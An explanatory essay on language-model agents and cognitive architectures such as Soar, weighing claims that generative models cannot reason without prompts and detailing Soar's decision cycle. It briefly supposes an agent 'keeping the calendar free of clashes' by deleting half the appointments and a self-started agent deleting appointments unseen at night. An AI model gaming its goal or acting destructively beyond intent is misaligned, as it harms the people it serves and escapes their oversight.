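# Cognitive architectures and generative AI: reasoning without prompts, and what safety would require

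## Generative models, agents and cognitive architectures

A generative model is a computer model trained to produce data such as text or images, usually by predicting the next piece from what came before. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are generative models. A person types a prompt, the input that starts a run of the model and normally states what the person wants, and the model produces an answer. Some researchers and companies argue that generative models as a class only respond to prompts, whereas a system built with memory, lasting goals and planning could reason without being asked. Work on systems of the second kind goes back to the 1950s, and much of it is called cognitive architecture. How far this contrast holds depends a good deal on how the terms are defined, and people on both sides use "model", "agent" and "architecture" loosely.

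### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Given a stretch of text, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary: how likely that token is to come next. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the standard formula for the probability of a whole text of L tokens:

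$$P_\theta(x_1, \dots, x_L) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here x_t is the token at position t, the vertical bar means "given", and θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers (typically billions of them) set during training. Suppose a model gives "Move" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, "the" 0.8 after "Move", and "dentist" 0.3 after "Move the". Then the probability of "Move the dentist" is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.12.

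The formula is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution over texts, whether the texts are shopping lists or proofs. So one can infer very little about what the text can contain from the remark that a model "only predicts the next word".

A program turns the probabilities into text by picking one token, appending it to the text and running the model on the result, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes. It can always pick the most likely token or choose at random, favouring more likely tokens. Generation usually stops when the model produces a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit, according to *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025).

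In ordinary use, the model's weights stay fixed whatever the user types, which is why *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the plain chatbot as stateless. A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation because the program around it sends the whole conversation back to the model with each new message. The context window limits how much the program can send. It is the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that the model can handle in one call. *Large Language Models* (2026) gives a limit of 4,096 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, and newer models can handle far more. Each run begins with input and ends with output, and the model computes nothing between runs.

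Reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens rewarded behaviour, made language models much better at long reasoning. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for correct final answers without specifying how to reach them. Over the training, its responses grew longer and began to include checks and fresh attempts, and its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model produced all of that extra reasoning as ordinary output, one token at a time.

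### From an answer to an agent

*From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) describes many early uses of language models as a single prompt followed by a single answer. For example, a woman who wants to keep her calendar free of clashes pastes Tuesday's appointments into a chatbot and asks whether any overlap. The chatbot replies that her dentist appointment (14:30 to 15:30) overlaps with the budget meeting (15:00 to 16:00) and suggests moving the dentist to Wednesday morning. The run then ends, leaving the calendar unchanged. If a colleague books something over her lunch an hour later, nothing happens until she pastes the list in again.

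In the second version a program sits around the model. It holds the instruction "no two appointments may overlap", and it can reach the calendar through two tools, one that lists appointments and one that moves them. It works like this:

1. The program puts the instruction, a description of the tools and a record of everything so far into a prompt, and runs the model.
2. The model outputs either a closing message or a request to use a tool, for instance to list Tuesday's appointments.
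3. If the output is a request, the program carries it out and adds the result to the record.
4. The program runs the model again on the longer prompt, and keeps going until an output contains no request.

Suppose the second request is to move the dental appointment to Wednesday at ten, and the booking system rejects it because the practice is closed then. The rejection is added to the record, and the model's next output requests Thursday instead. Another request lists the appointments, the list shows no overlap, and the model produces its final message.

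The second version is an agent, a system that repeatedly observes, chooses an action and acts in pursuit of a goal. The control loop is the program that feeds observations to the model, carries out its actions and calls it again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One user message can lead to hundreds of tool requests, and when the record grows too long for the context window, the program replaces it with a shorter one that represents what has happened. However long the cycle runs, it ends by sending the user a message and returning control to them.

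This notion of an agent is older than language models and does not depend on how the agent is built. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), which builds on a definition by the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, allows an agent to run on hand-written rules, reinforcement learning or a language model, provided that it interacts with its surroundings in a continuing loop and adjusts to the feedback. This excludes single calls to a model and fixed scripts, such as a script that moves every clashing appointment to nine the next morning even when nine is taken. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise does not count systems built on language models as agents unless they have this loop.

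A goal is a condition that the agent's actions serve to bring about or maintain. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, say that a goal includes both knowledge of the desired condition and a commitment to govern behaviour so as to reach it. A note on the fridge that reads "no clashes" supplies only the knowledge. In the calendar agent, the commitment comes from the control loop, which puts the instruction into every prompt, together with the model's training to follow instructions.

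Planning means working out a sequence of actions before taking them, by considering what each would lead to. The calendar agent does not need to plan if one move is enough. But suppose the budget meeting can move only if a room is free, and the room is free only if the team lunch moves first. If the agent tries moves one at a time, it may leave the calendar worse halfway through. Planning lets it find the right order before it changes anything. This planning can happen in the text a language model writes or in another component built for the purpose.

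### Model, system and goal

Much of the confusion in this area comes from failing to distinguish between the model, the system around it and the goal that the system pursues. In the calendar agent, each can change without the other two. The owner can switch to a newer language model and keep the same program and instruction. She can remove the tool that moves appointments, so that the program can only propose changes by email. The model and the goal stay the same, but the system can do much less damage. Or she can change the goal by editing one line of text, so that the agent now keeps her Friday afternoons empty.

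*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) formalises part of this separation. It describes an agent at any moment as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is everything around the model that supplies its input and connects it to the world. The agent's behaviour depends on both, so a test of a model alone can miss what a system built on it will do, and a good or bad result from a system may have little to do with its model.

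The software around the model varies widely between agents. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compared the source code of 13 coding agents. Seven relied mainly on a simple loop of alternating reasoning and action, much like the calendar agent's. Others ranged from a fixed pipeline with no feedback to a tree search over many candidate solutions. Aider gave the model no tools to call and left the user to steer, while Moatless Tools had 37 classes of action. Source code alone can't show how much each choice contributes to an agent's success, but the variation makes "what language models can do" seem a badly posed question when the evidence comes from agents. *Inside the Scaffold* counts the control loop as part of the scaffold, while *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls the loop's software the harness and keeps "scaffold" for the extra tools and memory. Bolin also calls this software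 the harness.

The goal is the hardest of the three to locate. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* treats it as a condition of a particular run, outside the agent's own components. In the calendar agent, it is a line of text that anybody can read. Newell also used the word in a sense that requires no stored text. At what he called the knowledge level, an observer predicts a system's behaviour from its goals and knowledge alone. If the system has goal G and knows that action A leads to G, the observer predicts that it will do A. The observer ascribes a goal because it predicts behaviour well, and that goal may not match the line in the file. An agent that "keeps the calendar free of clashes" by deleting half the appointments has satisfied the text, but an observer might ascribe a different goal to it.

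A system can be both a generative model and an agent, as Codex is, because "generative" describes how outputs are made and "agent" describes how a system is used. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent of this kind as "not only a generator of text" but also a controller that turns intent into procedures. A system can also be only one of the two. The chatbot that answered the question about Tuesday was generative but not an agent, and a robot that runs entirely on hand-written rules can be an agent without being generative.

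### Cognitive architectures

Robots of that last sort come from a research tradition that began with Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence. Newell defined an architecture as a fixed set of mechanisms that lets a system acquire content in a memory and use it to guide behaviour in pursuit of goals. He had in mind the difference between hardware and software, with the architecture staying the same whatever program is running. Because an architecture can run many different contents, it does not determine behaviour by itself. According to Newell and colleagues, behaviour also depends on the goal, the task environment and the system's knowledge.

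John Laird, who built the Soar architecture with Newell and Paul Rosenbloom, takes the same view. His *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) calls a cognitive architecture "task-independent infrastructure" and contrasts it with any single algorithm for a specific problem. A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories, processes and learning mechanisms that runs an agent across many tasks. Learning can add to the contents of the memories, but it cannot change which memories there are or how they connect. *Cognitive architectures* (Langley, Laird and Rogers, 2009) compares it to a building, where the foundation, roof and rooms count as architecture and the furniture does not. If a cognitive architecture were running the calendar agent, the appointments, the goal and the fact that dentists are hard to rebook would correspond to the furniture.

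*In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) traces the motivation for cognitive architectures through Newell's career. In August 1956 the Logic Theorist, a program by Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, produced the first mechanical proof of a theorem, but it could only do logic. In 1957 the same three men began work on the General Problem Solver, which kept the machinery for solving problems separate from the description of any particular problem. Its main method was an early form of planning. To get from Pittsburgh to an office in California, it would find the largest difference between the present state and the goal (some two thousand miles) and select an action that reduces it (a flight). If the traveller was not at an airport and had no ticket, the flight was not yet possible, and the program would treat that as a new problem to solve in the same way.

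When Newell and Simon studied recordings of people thinking aloud as they solved puzzles, many decisions looked like separate pieces of knowledge, each applied when the situation called for it. If-then rules captured this well, and from the late 1960s Newell built systems out of them. In 1973 he told psychologists that they would not understand the mind through one small experiment after another, and that they should build theories of the whole mind. A program that has to do everything with one set of mechanisms is such a theory, and any failure is visible when the program runs.

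Soar followed in 1982. ACT-R, the other long-lived architecture, belongs to a family that the psychologist John Anderson and his collaborators have developed since the late 1970s. Laird's *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains that ACT-R is mainly for modelling how people think and Soar is mainly for building capable agents, though researchers have used each for the other purpose. Soar has flown simulated fighter aircraft in military training exercises and has controlled robots and characters in computer games. Both architectures are still in use. *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) works with both and describes Soar as still evolving gradually.

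Language models have since brought the tradition back into wider discussion. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) used Soar as its standard example and applied the older vocabulary of memories and decision cycles to language-model agents. It is less clear how much of the underlying mechanisms carried over. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compared ten older architectures with eight families of agent software and 42 more specialised systems. They found that modern agents reproduce substantial parts of the older designs, often with no sign of borrowing, and that the remaining gaps are mostly in how the parts work together. These findings rest on Fan and Lan's own coding, so far without an independent second coder. Their warning about labels still seems right, because a "memory" may be a log of events, a searchable store or a library of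 skills, and these affect an agent's behaviour quite differently.

Newell's definition does not quite fit a language agent. The control loop and its stores are clearly architecture, and the text in those stores is content. The weights are harder to classify because they stay fixed during use, as an architecture should, but also hold most of the agent's knowledge.

### Four families of design

Four families of design matter for the claim that a system can reason without a prompt.

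- Rule-based architectures, such as Soar, match stored if-then rules against the current situation and select one operation at a time.
- Planners with a learned world model, a component that predicts how a situation will change if a given action is taken, compare possible courses of action by their predicted results.
- Systems that choose their own experience select what to try or practise next, for instance according to how much they are likely to learn from it.
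- Language models run in a loop are generative models that an ordinary program supplies with memory and tools and calls again and again, sometimes on a timer.

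## What it means to reason without a prompt

Peter Voss is one of the most persistent advocates of the view that generative models can only respond. An engineer who helped coin "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a term for computer systems with the general mental abilities of a person, he runs a company that is trying to build such a system. In *Cognitive AI vs Statistical AI*, Voss classifies language models as "statistical AI". Developers train these models on a mass of data collected beforehand, and the result is "frozen, read-only AI" that can't absorb new facts as they arrive. He thinks the usual remedies (further training, attached databases, long context windows and web searches) only patch the problem.

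Voss favours an alternative, "cognitive AI", which would take in one sentence or idea at a time and check it against what it already knows. If someone told it on Monday that Tina has a dog and on Tuesday that Tina has never owned a pet, it should notice the conflict and ask about it, or look into it, without being told to. Voss wants this "pro-active, self-directed reasoning and decision making" to work without a person there to validate it.

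Voss has two separate complaints here, one about learning and one about initiative. A thermostat switches the heating on unasked although it learns nothing, while a clerk who learns something every day may still do only what the boss asks. So even if Voss is right that language models can't learn on the job, it doesn't follow that they can't start a task unprompted.

Voss gives little evidence for his claim that his company's system, INSA (Integrated Neuro-Symbolic Architecture), has solved the main technical problems. In *The Secret is Out*, he puts INSA at roughly the language and reasoning level of a three- or four-year-old, after less than ten person-years of work. He says that his 12-person team checks each stage with its own benchmarks and with standard cognitive tests, but he reports no scores or other measurements. Outsiders can't test the system themselves either, because the company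 won't release the technology until the team has validated it. Voss is also looking for a strategic partner, and says that about 50 more people could take the system to adult level in 18 to 24 months. He was still making the general case for cognitive AI in February 2026, in a talk that FUTO's *Beyond LLMs* (2026) advertised as "The Promise of Cognitive AI".

*Concepts is All You Need* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) reports an August 2023 comparison of an earlier system called AIGO with two chatbots, GPT-4 and Claude 2. The researchers gave each system 419 simple statements, then asked it 737 questions. Some statements corrected others. For example, one said that Tina wants a dog and a cat, and a later one said that she actually wants only a cat. AIGO scored 88.89%, Claude 2 scored 35.33% and GPT-4 scored less than 1%.

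Voss and Jovanović graded the answers themselves, though they write that an external party should ideally develop such benchmarks. The version of GPT-4 they used could handle 8,000 tokens. Even at ten tokens each, the statements and questions total more than 11,000, so the early facts may have dropped out of the prompt. That can't explain Claude 2's score, because its limit was 100,000 tokens, and AIGO may have been better at keeping track of changing facts than the chatbots of 2023. But the test didn't measure initiative, because every answer, including AIGO's, was a response to a question.

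In *Cognition is All You Need*, Spivack, Douglas and colleagues (2024) propose keeping language models, which Voss would replace, and adding a second layer on top. They worked at Mindcorp, which was developing a product of this kind. In the lower, "conversational" layer, a language model reads and writes text. The upper, "cognitive" layer is software that holds the plans, memories and formal knowledge, runs the agents, and calls the model when it needs language. It can revise a plan in the background, for instance when something the plan depends on runs late. Spivack and colleagues describe such a system as "capable of self-directed thought" and list 18 requirements for it, including planning, memory retrieval and metacognition (monitoring and adjusting one's own reasoning).

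The paper reports no experiment on the cognitive layer, and the product was still secret when the paper was written. The studies it cites are mostly about people who worked with chatbots. In one, AI made consultants faster but raised the likelihood of error by 19 percentage points on a task outside the AI's competence. This is a reason to distrust a 2023 chatbot on difficult work, but it isn't evidence that a cognitive layer would fix the problem. Some of the paper's requirements are also fairly ordinary by now. For example, it calls for software outside the model's transcript to run the agents, which the calendar agent's control loop already does.

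### Three kinds of independence

People who say that a system reasons "independently" may mean any of three things.

- A **self-started run** is a stretch of computation that no person's request set off. If the calendar agent checks for clashes whenever a booking arrives, the booking starts the run, and the owner may be asleep.
- A **self-chosen task** is a piece of work that the system formulated itself in the service of a goal it was given. The owner wants no clashes, and the agent settles on moving the dentist to Thursday.
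- A **self-chosen goal** is an end that neither the designer nor the user specified. The agent would have one if it began to keep Thursdays empty for some reason that served nobody's instruction.

A system can have one of these without the others. If the owner types "fix whatever most needs fixing in my week", she has requested the run but left the system to choose the task. A script that deletes old files at midnight starts without her but doesn't choose its task. The table applies the three terms to six cases that are hard to classify.

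| System | Self-started run | Self-chosen task | Self-chosen goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes: a fall in temperature sets it off | No: it can only switch the heating on or off | No: someone set it to 20 °C |
| Scheduled script | Yes, in a thin sense: the clock starts it, but a person wrote the schedule | No: its steps are fixed | No |
| Chess program that thinks on its opponent's time | Yes, within a game that someone started | Barely: it selects which moves to examine, by a fixed method | No: the programmer made winning the aim |
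| Soar agent left running | Yes: its cycle repeats without requests (one such agent ran for 30 days) | Often: it can set itself subgoals when its knowledge runs out | Not in ordinary use: a designer or user supplies the top goal |
| Language model woken by a timer | The model, no; the whole system, yes | It depends on the text: no for "list today's clashes", yes for "keep my week in order" | Not by design: the text states the goal |
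| Person waiting for instructions | Yes: thinking goes on during the wait | Yes: the person may guess the next job and prepare for it | Yes, on most views: no designer wrote the person's ends |

Every row has some kind of "yes" in the first column, which suggests that self-started runs are easy to achieve. For practical purposes, a run is self-started if nobody needs to be present, or even remember the arrangement, when it begins. Whoever set the thermostat could be said to have requested all its later runs in advance, but by that standard no machine could ever start itself, since somebody installed every one of them.

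Chess programs suggest that unprompted reasoning does not need a new kind of machine. While the opponent is thinking, a program can predict the next move and work out a reply, so that it can answer at once if the prediction is right. Nobody asks for this calculation, which may cover millions of positions and go unused if the opponent plays something else. Chess programs have done this for decades without a cognitive architecture.

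A system can choose its own tasks to a greater or lesser degree. A rough test is whether someone who had read only the instruction could have named the task beforehand. Anyone could name a thermostat's task, but an agent told to "keep my week in order" might write to its owner's dentist, which she may not have expected.

As the last row shows, a person can wait for instructions and still have goals. A waiter ready to take an order may also be planning a move to Lisbon. Whether people choose their goals or get them from genes and upbringing is an old dispute, but nobody specified those goals the way a programmer specifies winning as the goal of a chess program. A machine's unspecified goal could be as minor as a chess program's tendency, acquired in training, to prolong games it has already won.

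Working out a goal is different from choosing one. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an agent in unfamiliar environments without instructions in words, so it must infer its goal. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard control program and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning state between requests, so the software around the model accounts for the 37-point gap. Astra's performance removes one reason to think that language models need to be told what is wanted, but the test's designers still chose the goals it had to find.

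### The argument, premise by premise

Neither Voss nor Spivack and colleagues set their position out as a formal argument. A reasonable reconstruction, with the conclusion about safety that others attach to it, goes like this:

1. A generative model computes only when something gives it input.
2. A system that computes only on input cannot reason independently.
3. Cognitive architectures run on their own cycle, with their own goals.
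4. Therefore cognitive architectures reason independently, and they need a different kind of safety.

**Premise 1** is true of the model but can be false of the system. Although the model sits idle between runs, the program around it can call it when an email arrives or a timer goes off. The parts of a cognitive architecture also wait for input. Soar's rule-matching routine, for example, computes nothing until the surrounding program passes it a situation to match. One component that waits for input doesn't make the whole system passive, since by that standard every computer program would be passive.

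The word "input" also covers both requests, which state what somebody wants, and observations, such as temperature readings, which only describe how things are. All agents, including people, need observations, and it is hard to see why that should make them less independent. The premise sounds damaging because "prompt" suggests a request.

Whether Premise 2 is true depends on what "independently" means. If it means "in a run that nobody requested", the premise is nearly a tautology about the bare model. If it means "by working out the steps oneself", the premise is false. A student in an exam reasons independently in this second sense, even though the examiner set the question and the student would not otherwise have thought about it. DeepSeek-R1 did too when it came to check its own work, a step nobody had specified.

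Premise 3 is half right, because a cognitive architecture does run on its own cycle, but its goals come from people. In Soar, a designer or user supplies the top goal, or the knowledge that produces it. At Voss's company, about half of the team are what he calls "AI psychologists", who write the curricula and tests for every stage of the system's development. Spivack and colleagues say that human intelligence makes AI "more goal directed".

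In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) complain that most AI work uses the programmer's intelligence to solve a particular problem, when the point was to build a system with intelligence of its own. They want agents that "proactively initiate actions". We can ask of goals, as they do of intelligence, whether they belong to the system or to the programmer. When cognitive AI asks about Tina's dog, it chooses the task itself, since nobody wrote that question, and this is a real achievement. But somebody built the system to look for contradictions, and the question serves that person's goal.

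Voss could reply that people's drives also come from outside, yet we still call their goals their own. This seems fair as a point about people, but it supports his opponents' case just as much. If a goal that a programmer stored in Soar can become the agent's own by steering its behaviour for long enough, so can a line of text in the calendar agent's instructions.

The conclusion holds only in a weaker form. Some cognitive architectures start their own runs and choose their own tasks, and so do some systems built on language models. The safety problem comes from those two properties, whatever the design. A language agent that starts itself at three in the morning with permission to delete appointments can do harm before anyone sees what it decided to do, while a Soar agent in a closed simulation mostly cannot. Designs may well differ in how easily people can inspect their reasoning, but that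 needs separate evidence because it doesn't follow from who starts the run. Voss makes working without a human validator a defining requirement of cognitive AI. He promises to release it only after the team has fully validated that its learning is safe and reliable, but he doesn't say what that validation would consist of.

### Do generative models reason at all?

Spivack and colleagues go further, claiming that a chatbot's messages are "purely probabilistic streams of guesses" that involve no reasoning. Voss and Jovanović make a milder claim in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, that language models "fundamentally lack robust reasoning" because they work from correlations. Yann LeCun's case against language models is a separate one, which rests on planning with a world model. If Spivack and colleagues were right, it would hardly matter whether a language agent can start its own runs, since a run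 started by a timer would still only imitate reasoning.

Part of Spivack and colleagues' claim can be tested. They say that a language model can solve a mathematical problem if the problem mirrors ones from its training, whereas cognitive AI could devise a new proof. New proofs are therefore a fair test by their own standard, and language models produced a great many of them in 2026.

In February, OpenAI published attempts at First Proof, a set of research problems that the experts who contributed them had already solved. At least a couple of the problems had been open for years before that. After feedback from specialists, the company thought at least five of its model's proofs were probably correct. In May, another OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about unit distances, which no human had resolved. Quanta Magazine called it the first historically significant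 proof from an AI model, and noted that human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

The October results are even harder to explain as copying. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes OpenAI's release of 372 results in one day, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard (roughly, as hard as the hardest puzzles whose solutions are easy to check) to do even slightly better than a standard method of approximation. The proof has a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. In text messages he published on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike either of the two codes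 she would have expected. She also found many of the paper's citations irrelevant, and the writing so bad that she needed an AI model to help her read it. Aaronson thought that humans had so far understood almost none of the 372 proofs.

On 26 October, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI announced results on three further subjects: the local smoothing and Kakeya conjectures in analysis, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (which turned out to be false), and the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, as a mathematical object. It described the manuscripts as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, relates that on 20 November Levent Alpöge got Anthropic's models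 to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Aaronson's title ironically uses "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for language models from 2021.

Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, which researchers have treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem. It concerns the permanent of an n × n matrix, a relative of the determinant in which all the signs are plus. The conjecture is that no circuit built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent with a number of gates that grows only polynomially in n. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the two lower bounds on the size of the circuit:

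$$\text{Anthropic: } \exp\!\left(\Omega(\log^{4/3} n)\right) \qquad \text{OpenAI: } \exp\!\left(\Omega(\log^{5/4} n)\right)$$

The Ω means "at least some constant times". A polynomial n^k equals exp(k log n), so a function with any power of log n above 1 in the exponent eventually outgrows every polynomial, and both bounds do. The bounds differ, which suggests that the two companies' models found different arguments. That would be odd if both had retrieved something from their training data.

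This evidence settles the testable part of the claim. A model that could only solve problems resembling solved ones would not have proved conjectures that had defeated specialists for decades, unless "resembling" covers everything in mathematics. Lean is a proof checker, which only accepts or rejects steps, so something else had to come up with Moshkovitz's "bizarre code". This weakens the possible objection that the surrounding software did the reasoning and that Lean is just the sort of symbolic tool a cognitive layer would contain. OpenAI also presents the October results as the work of its models.

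Spivack and colleagues predicted that language models would go on improving at reasoning and that the improvements "will still be mimicry". The second part is untestable, since it's hard to think of a proof a model could produce that would count against it. If mimicry can produce new and correct proofs of famous conjectures, the word can no longer be used to predict what a system will be unable to do, and the dispute has moved to the different question of whether the model understands anything. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) calls this kind of retreat a "neverending shell game", in which critics name a new impossible task each time AI does the previous one.

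Voss and Jovanović's word "robust" holds up better. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes models that excel at some problems and fail surprisingly on very similar ones, and quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". A list of successes also doesn't give a success rate. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, when OpenAI reported ten solved problems in August, its researcher Noam Brown added that the company had tried other major problems without success.

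Brown's remark that "we did try" also suggests that staff picked the targets. Experts set the First Proof problems, Erdős posed the unit distance problem, and Alpöge got the models to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Within a run, the models evidently chose tasks of their own, because nobody could have told them to build a code that nobody had thought of. This already fits poorly with the division of labour that the mathematician Terence Tao foresaw in June, in which people would claim "the creative parts" and AI would do most of the technical work (*IEEE Spectrum*, quoted in Willison, 2026). But in none of these accounts does a model take up a conjecture unasked. Even that would have shown little independence, because the conjectures had been famous for decades.

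Models can help people find questions. In a survey of more than 1,800 scientists, OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* found that 68% had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. But those scientists had asked it to, and they chose which ideas to pursue. Anthropic (2026) published a call for evaluations to move from solving problems to generating questions about which problems are worth solving. One way to do that would be to give a model a timer, a set of tools and a loose instruction such as "do some worthwhile mathematics", and have mathematicians judge its choice of problems before they look at any proofs. Success would show that the model can start its own runs and choose its own tasks well, but a person would still have given it the goal.

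## How a rule-based architecture decides what to do next

A Soar agent keeps running without a timer or a request. The Soar manual's simplified version of the whole algorithm begins with "while (HALT not true) Cycle". The program runs one decision cycle after another until one of its rules stops it or a person interrupts. A thermostat runs in much the same way, so the loop alone doesn't amount to reasoning. The agent reasons inside the cycle, mostly when it doesn't know what to do.

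### What the agent remembers

Soar's working memory holds the agent's current situation, including data from its sensors, conclusions it has drawn and its active goals. Each entry is a triple of object, attribute and value, such as "block B, on top of, table". The words have no built-in meaning, so a programmer could call the blocks "chandeliers", to use the manual's example, as long as every rule uses the same name.

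The agent also has three long-term memories. Procedural memory holds the if-then rules that encode its skills. Semantic memory holds facts, such as a map of the building it works in. Episodic memory holds its past experiences. Soar stores a snapshot of the situation after every decision, so a robot can later look up where it last saw somebody.

Rules fire (take effect) whenever their conditions match working memory. Soar doesn't keep all its facts there because, as Laird explains, matching rules takes much more computation as working memory grows. To retrieve a fact or an episode, a rule has to write a partial description into working memory, such as "a room with a bin in it", and Soar fetches the best match.

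### The decision cycle

An operator is a single step that the agent can decide to take, such as moving a block, adding two numbers or looking something up in memory. Many rule-based systems pick one rule at a time and run it. Soar instead uses separate rules to propose an operator, to evaluate it and to apply it, and many rules can contribute to one decision. The cycle has five phases:

1. **Input.** New sensor data and the results of memory lookups enter working memory.
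2. **Elaboration.** All matching rules fire in parallel. Some draw conclusions, for instance that a block is clear because nothing is on top of it. Others propose operators or compare the proposals. What these rules add lasts only while their conditions hold, so a robot's proposal to drive forward disappears when somebody steps in front of it. The phase ends when no rule has anything left to add or withdraw.
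3. **Selection.** A fixed procedure tries to pick one operator.
4. **Application.** Rules for the selected operator change working memory or write a command for the motors. These changes remain even after the rules stop matching.
5. **Output.** Soar sends any commands to the motors or to other outside systems.

Rules compare operators by creating preferences. A preference can prohibit or reject an operator, rank it above another, mark it as best or worst, or indicate that the choice doesn't matter. To select an operator, Soar first removes those that are prohibited or rejected, then any that are worse than another candidate. Next, it favours operators marked "best" and drops those marked "worst". If one operator is left, Soar selects it. If several are left and the rules have marked them as equally good, Soar picks one at random.

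Reinforcement learning can bias that random choice by assigning each operator an expected reward, but only among the operators that remain after filtering. A rule that prohibits driving into people therefore still applies, whatever the agent has learned from reward.

### When the rules run out

Sometimes this procedure can't settle what to do next. The result is an impasse, and Laird distinguishes three kinds:

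- **State no-change.** No rule proposes an operator, so the agent has to come up with one.
- **Operator tie or conflict.** Rules propose several operators, and the preferences either don't separate them or contradict each other. The agent has to work out which is better.
- **Operator no-change.** The same operator stays selected from one cycle to the next, usually because no rule can carry it out directly. A robot may have selected "fetch the stapler" and have no rule for fetching. It then has to build the action from smaller ones, such as finding the stapler and going to it. Sometimes the action simply takes a while, and the agent only needs to wait.

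The manual lists ties and conflicts as separate categories and adds another for contradictory commands, such as when one rule requires an operator that another prohibits.

When the agent reaches an impasse, the architecture creates a substate, a separate workspace for resolving it. The substate has its own proposals and preferences and runs on the same decision cycle. Its rules can read everything in the state above, but motor commands have to pass through the top state so that the agent can monitor all its interaction with the outside world in one place. If the agent reaches another impasse in the substate, the architecture creates another substate below it.

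Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird called this property "universal subgoaling" in their first full account of the system, *SOAR* (1987). Any decision that the agent can't make directly can become a goal, including a decision about how to decide. Soar therefore has no separate planning module. An agent can plan in a substate if it has rules for predicting what its operators do.

While an agent works in a substate, the states above it stay active. The manual gives the example of an agent that is deciding whether to move block A or block B when a child throws block A out of a window. This changes the input, which removes the proposal to move A and ends the impasse.

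### Two moves in the blocks world

Blocks A, B and C stand side by side on a table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. In the Soar manual's demonstration program, rules propose all six possible moves and mark them as equally good, so Soar picks one at random and no tie arises. A slightly different program would reach an impasse. If its only proposal rule were "if the goal has one block on another, and both are clear, propose that move", two moves would qualify, A onto B and B onto C.

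No preference favors one move over another, so a tie impasse occurs and the architecture creates a substate. In the substate, the agent copies the situation and tries each move on the copy without moving the real blocks.

- **A onto B.** This puts a block where it belongs, but B still has to move and now has A on top of it. An evaluation rule marks the result as a failure.
- **B onto C.** A and B are both clear, so the agent can simulate moving A onto B next. That completes the tower, and an evaluation rule marks the result as a success.

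The substate returns a preference to the state above that ranks moving B onto C as better than moving A onto B. The filters now leave a single operator, so the impasse ends, Soar deletes the substate, and the agent actually moves B onto C. In the next cycle the rule proposes only moving A onto B, which finishes the tower.

Soar also learns from the episode, through a mechanism called chunking. It traces back through the rules that fired in the substate, and collects the facts about the original situation that the result depended on. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. Soar also replaces the particular blocks with variables, so the new rule reads roughly like this:

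> If the goal is to have X on Y and Y on Z, and all three blocks are clear, then moving Y onto Z is better than moving X onto Y.

Next time, the rule fires during elaboration and the agent moves the right block without a tie or a simulation. The rule also works for blocks D, E and F. People can read the rule, so this kind of learning is easier to inspect than a change to a neural network's weights.

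Soar doesn't use chunking when a substate's decisions involved chance, and it learns nothing from an impasse that the outside world removed, as the child did. More importantly, the new rule carries over any errors in the reasoning that produced it. If the evaluation rule had wrongly marked the first move as a success, the agent would have learned to make that mistake faster.

### Who put the goal there

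The proposal rule in this example checks the goal in working memory, where one of the programmer's rules put it at the start. In the manual's own program, the goal is represented only in a single rule that recognises the finished tower and halts Soar. Without that rule, the agent would keep moving blocks forever. Belief-desire-intention agents, another long-lived family, keep their goals in a more definite place.

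The architecture, by contrast, created the subgoal of comparing those two moves because the agent was stuck. Nobody asked for the comparison, and the programmer may never have foreseen that the moves would tie. The subgoal is a self-chosen task but not a self-chosen goal, because the comparison matters only if somebody wants a tower. Soar agents could already set themselves such tasks in the 1980s.

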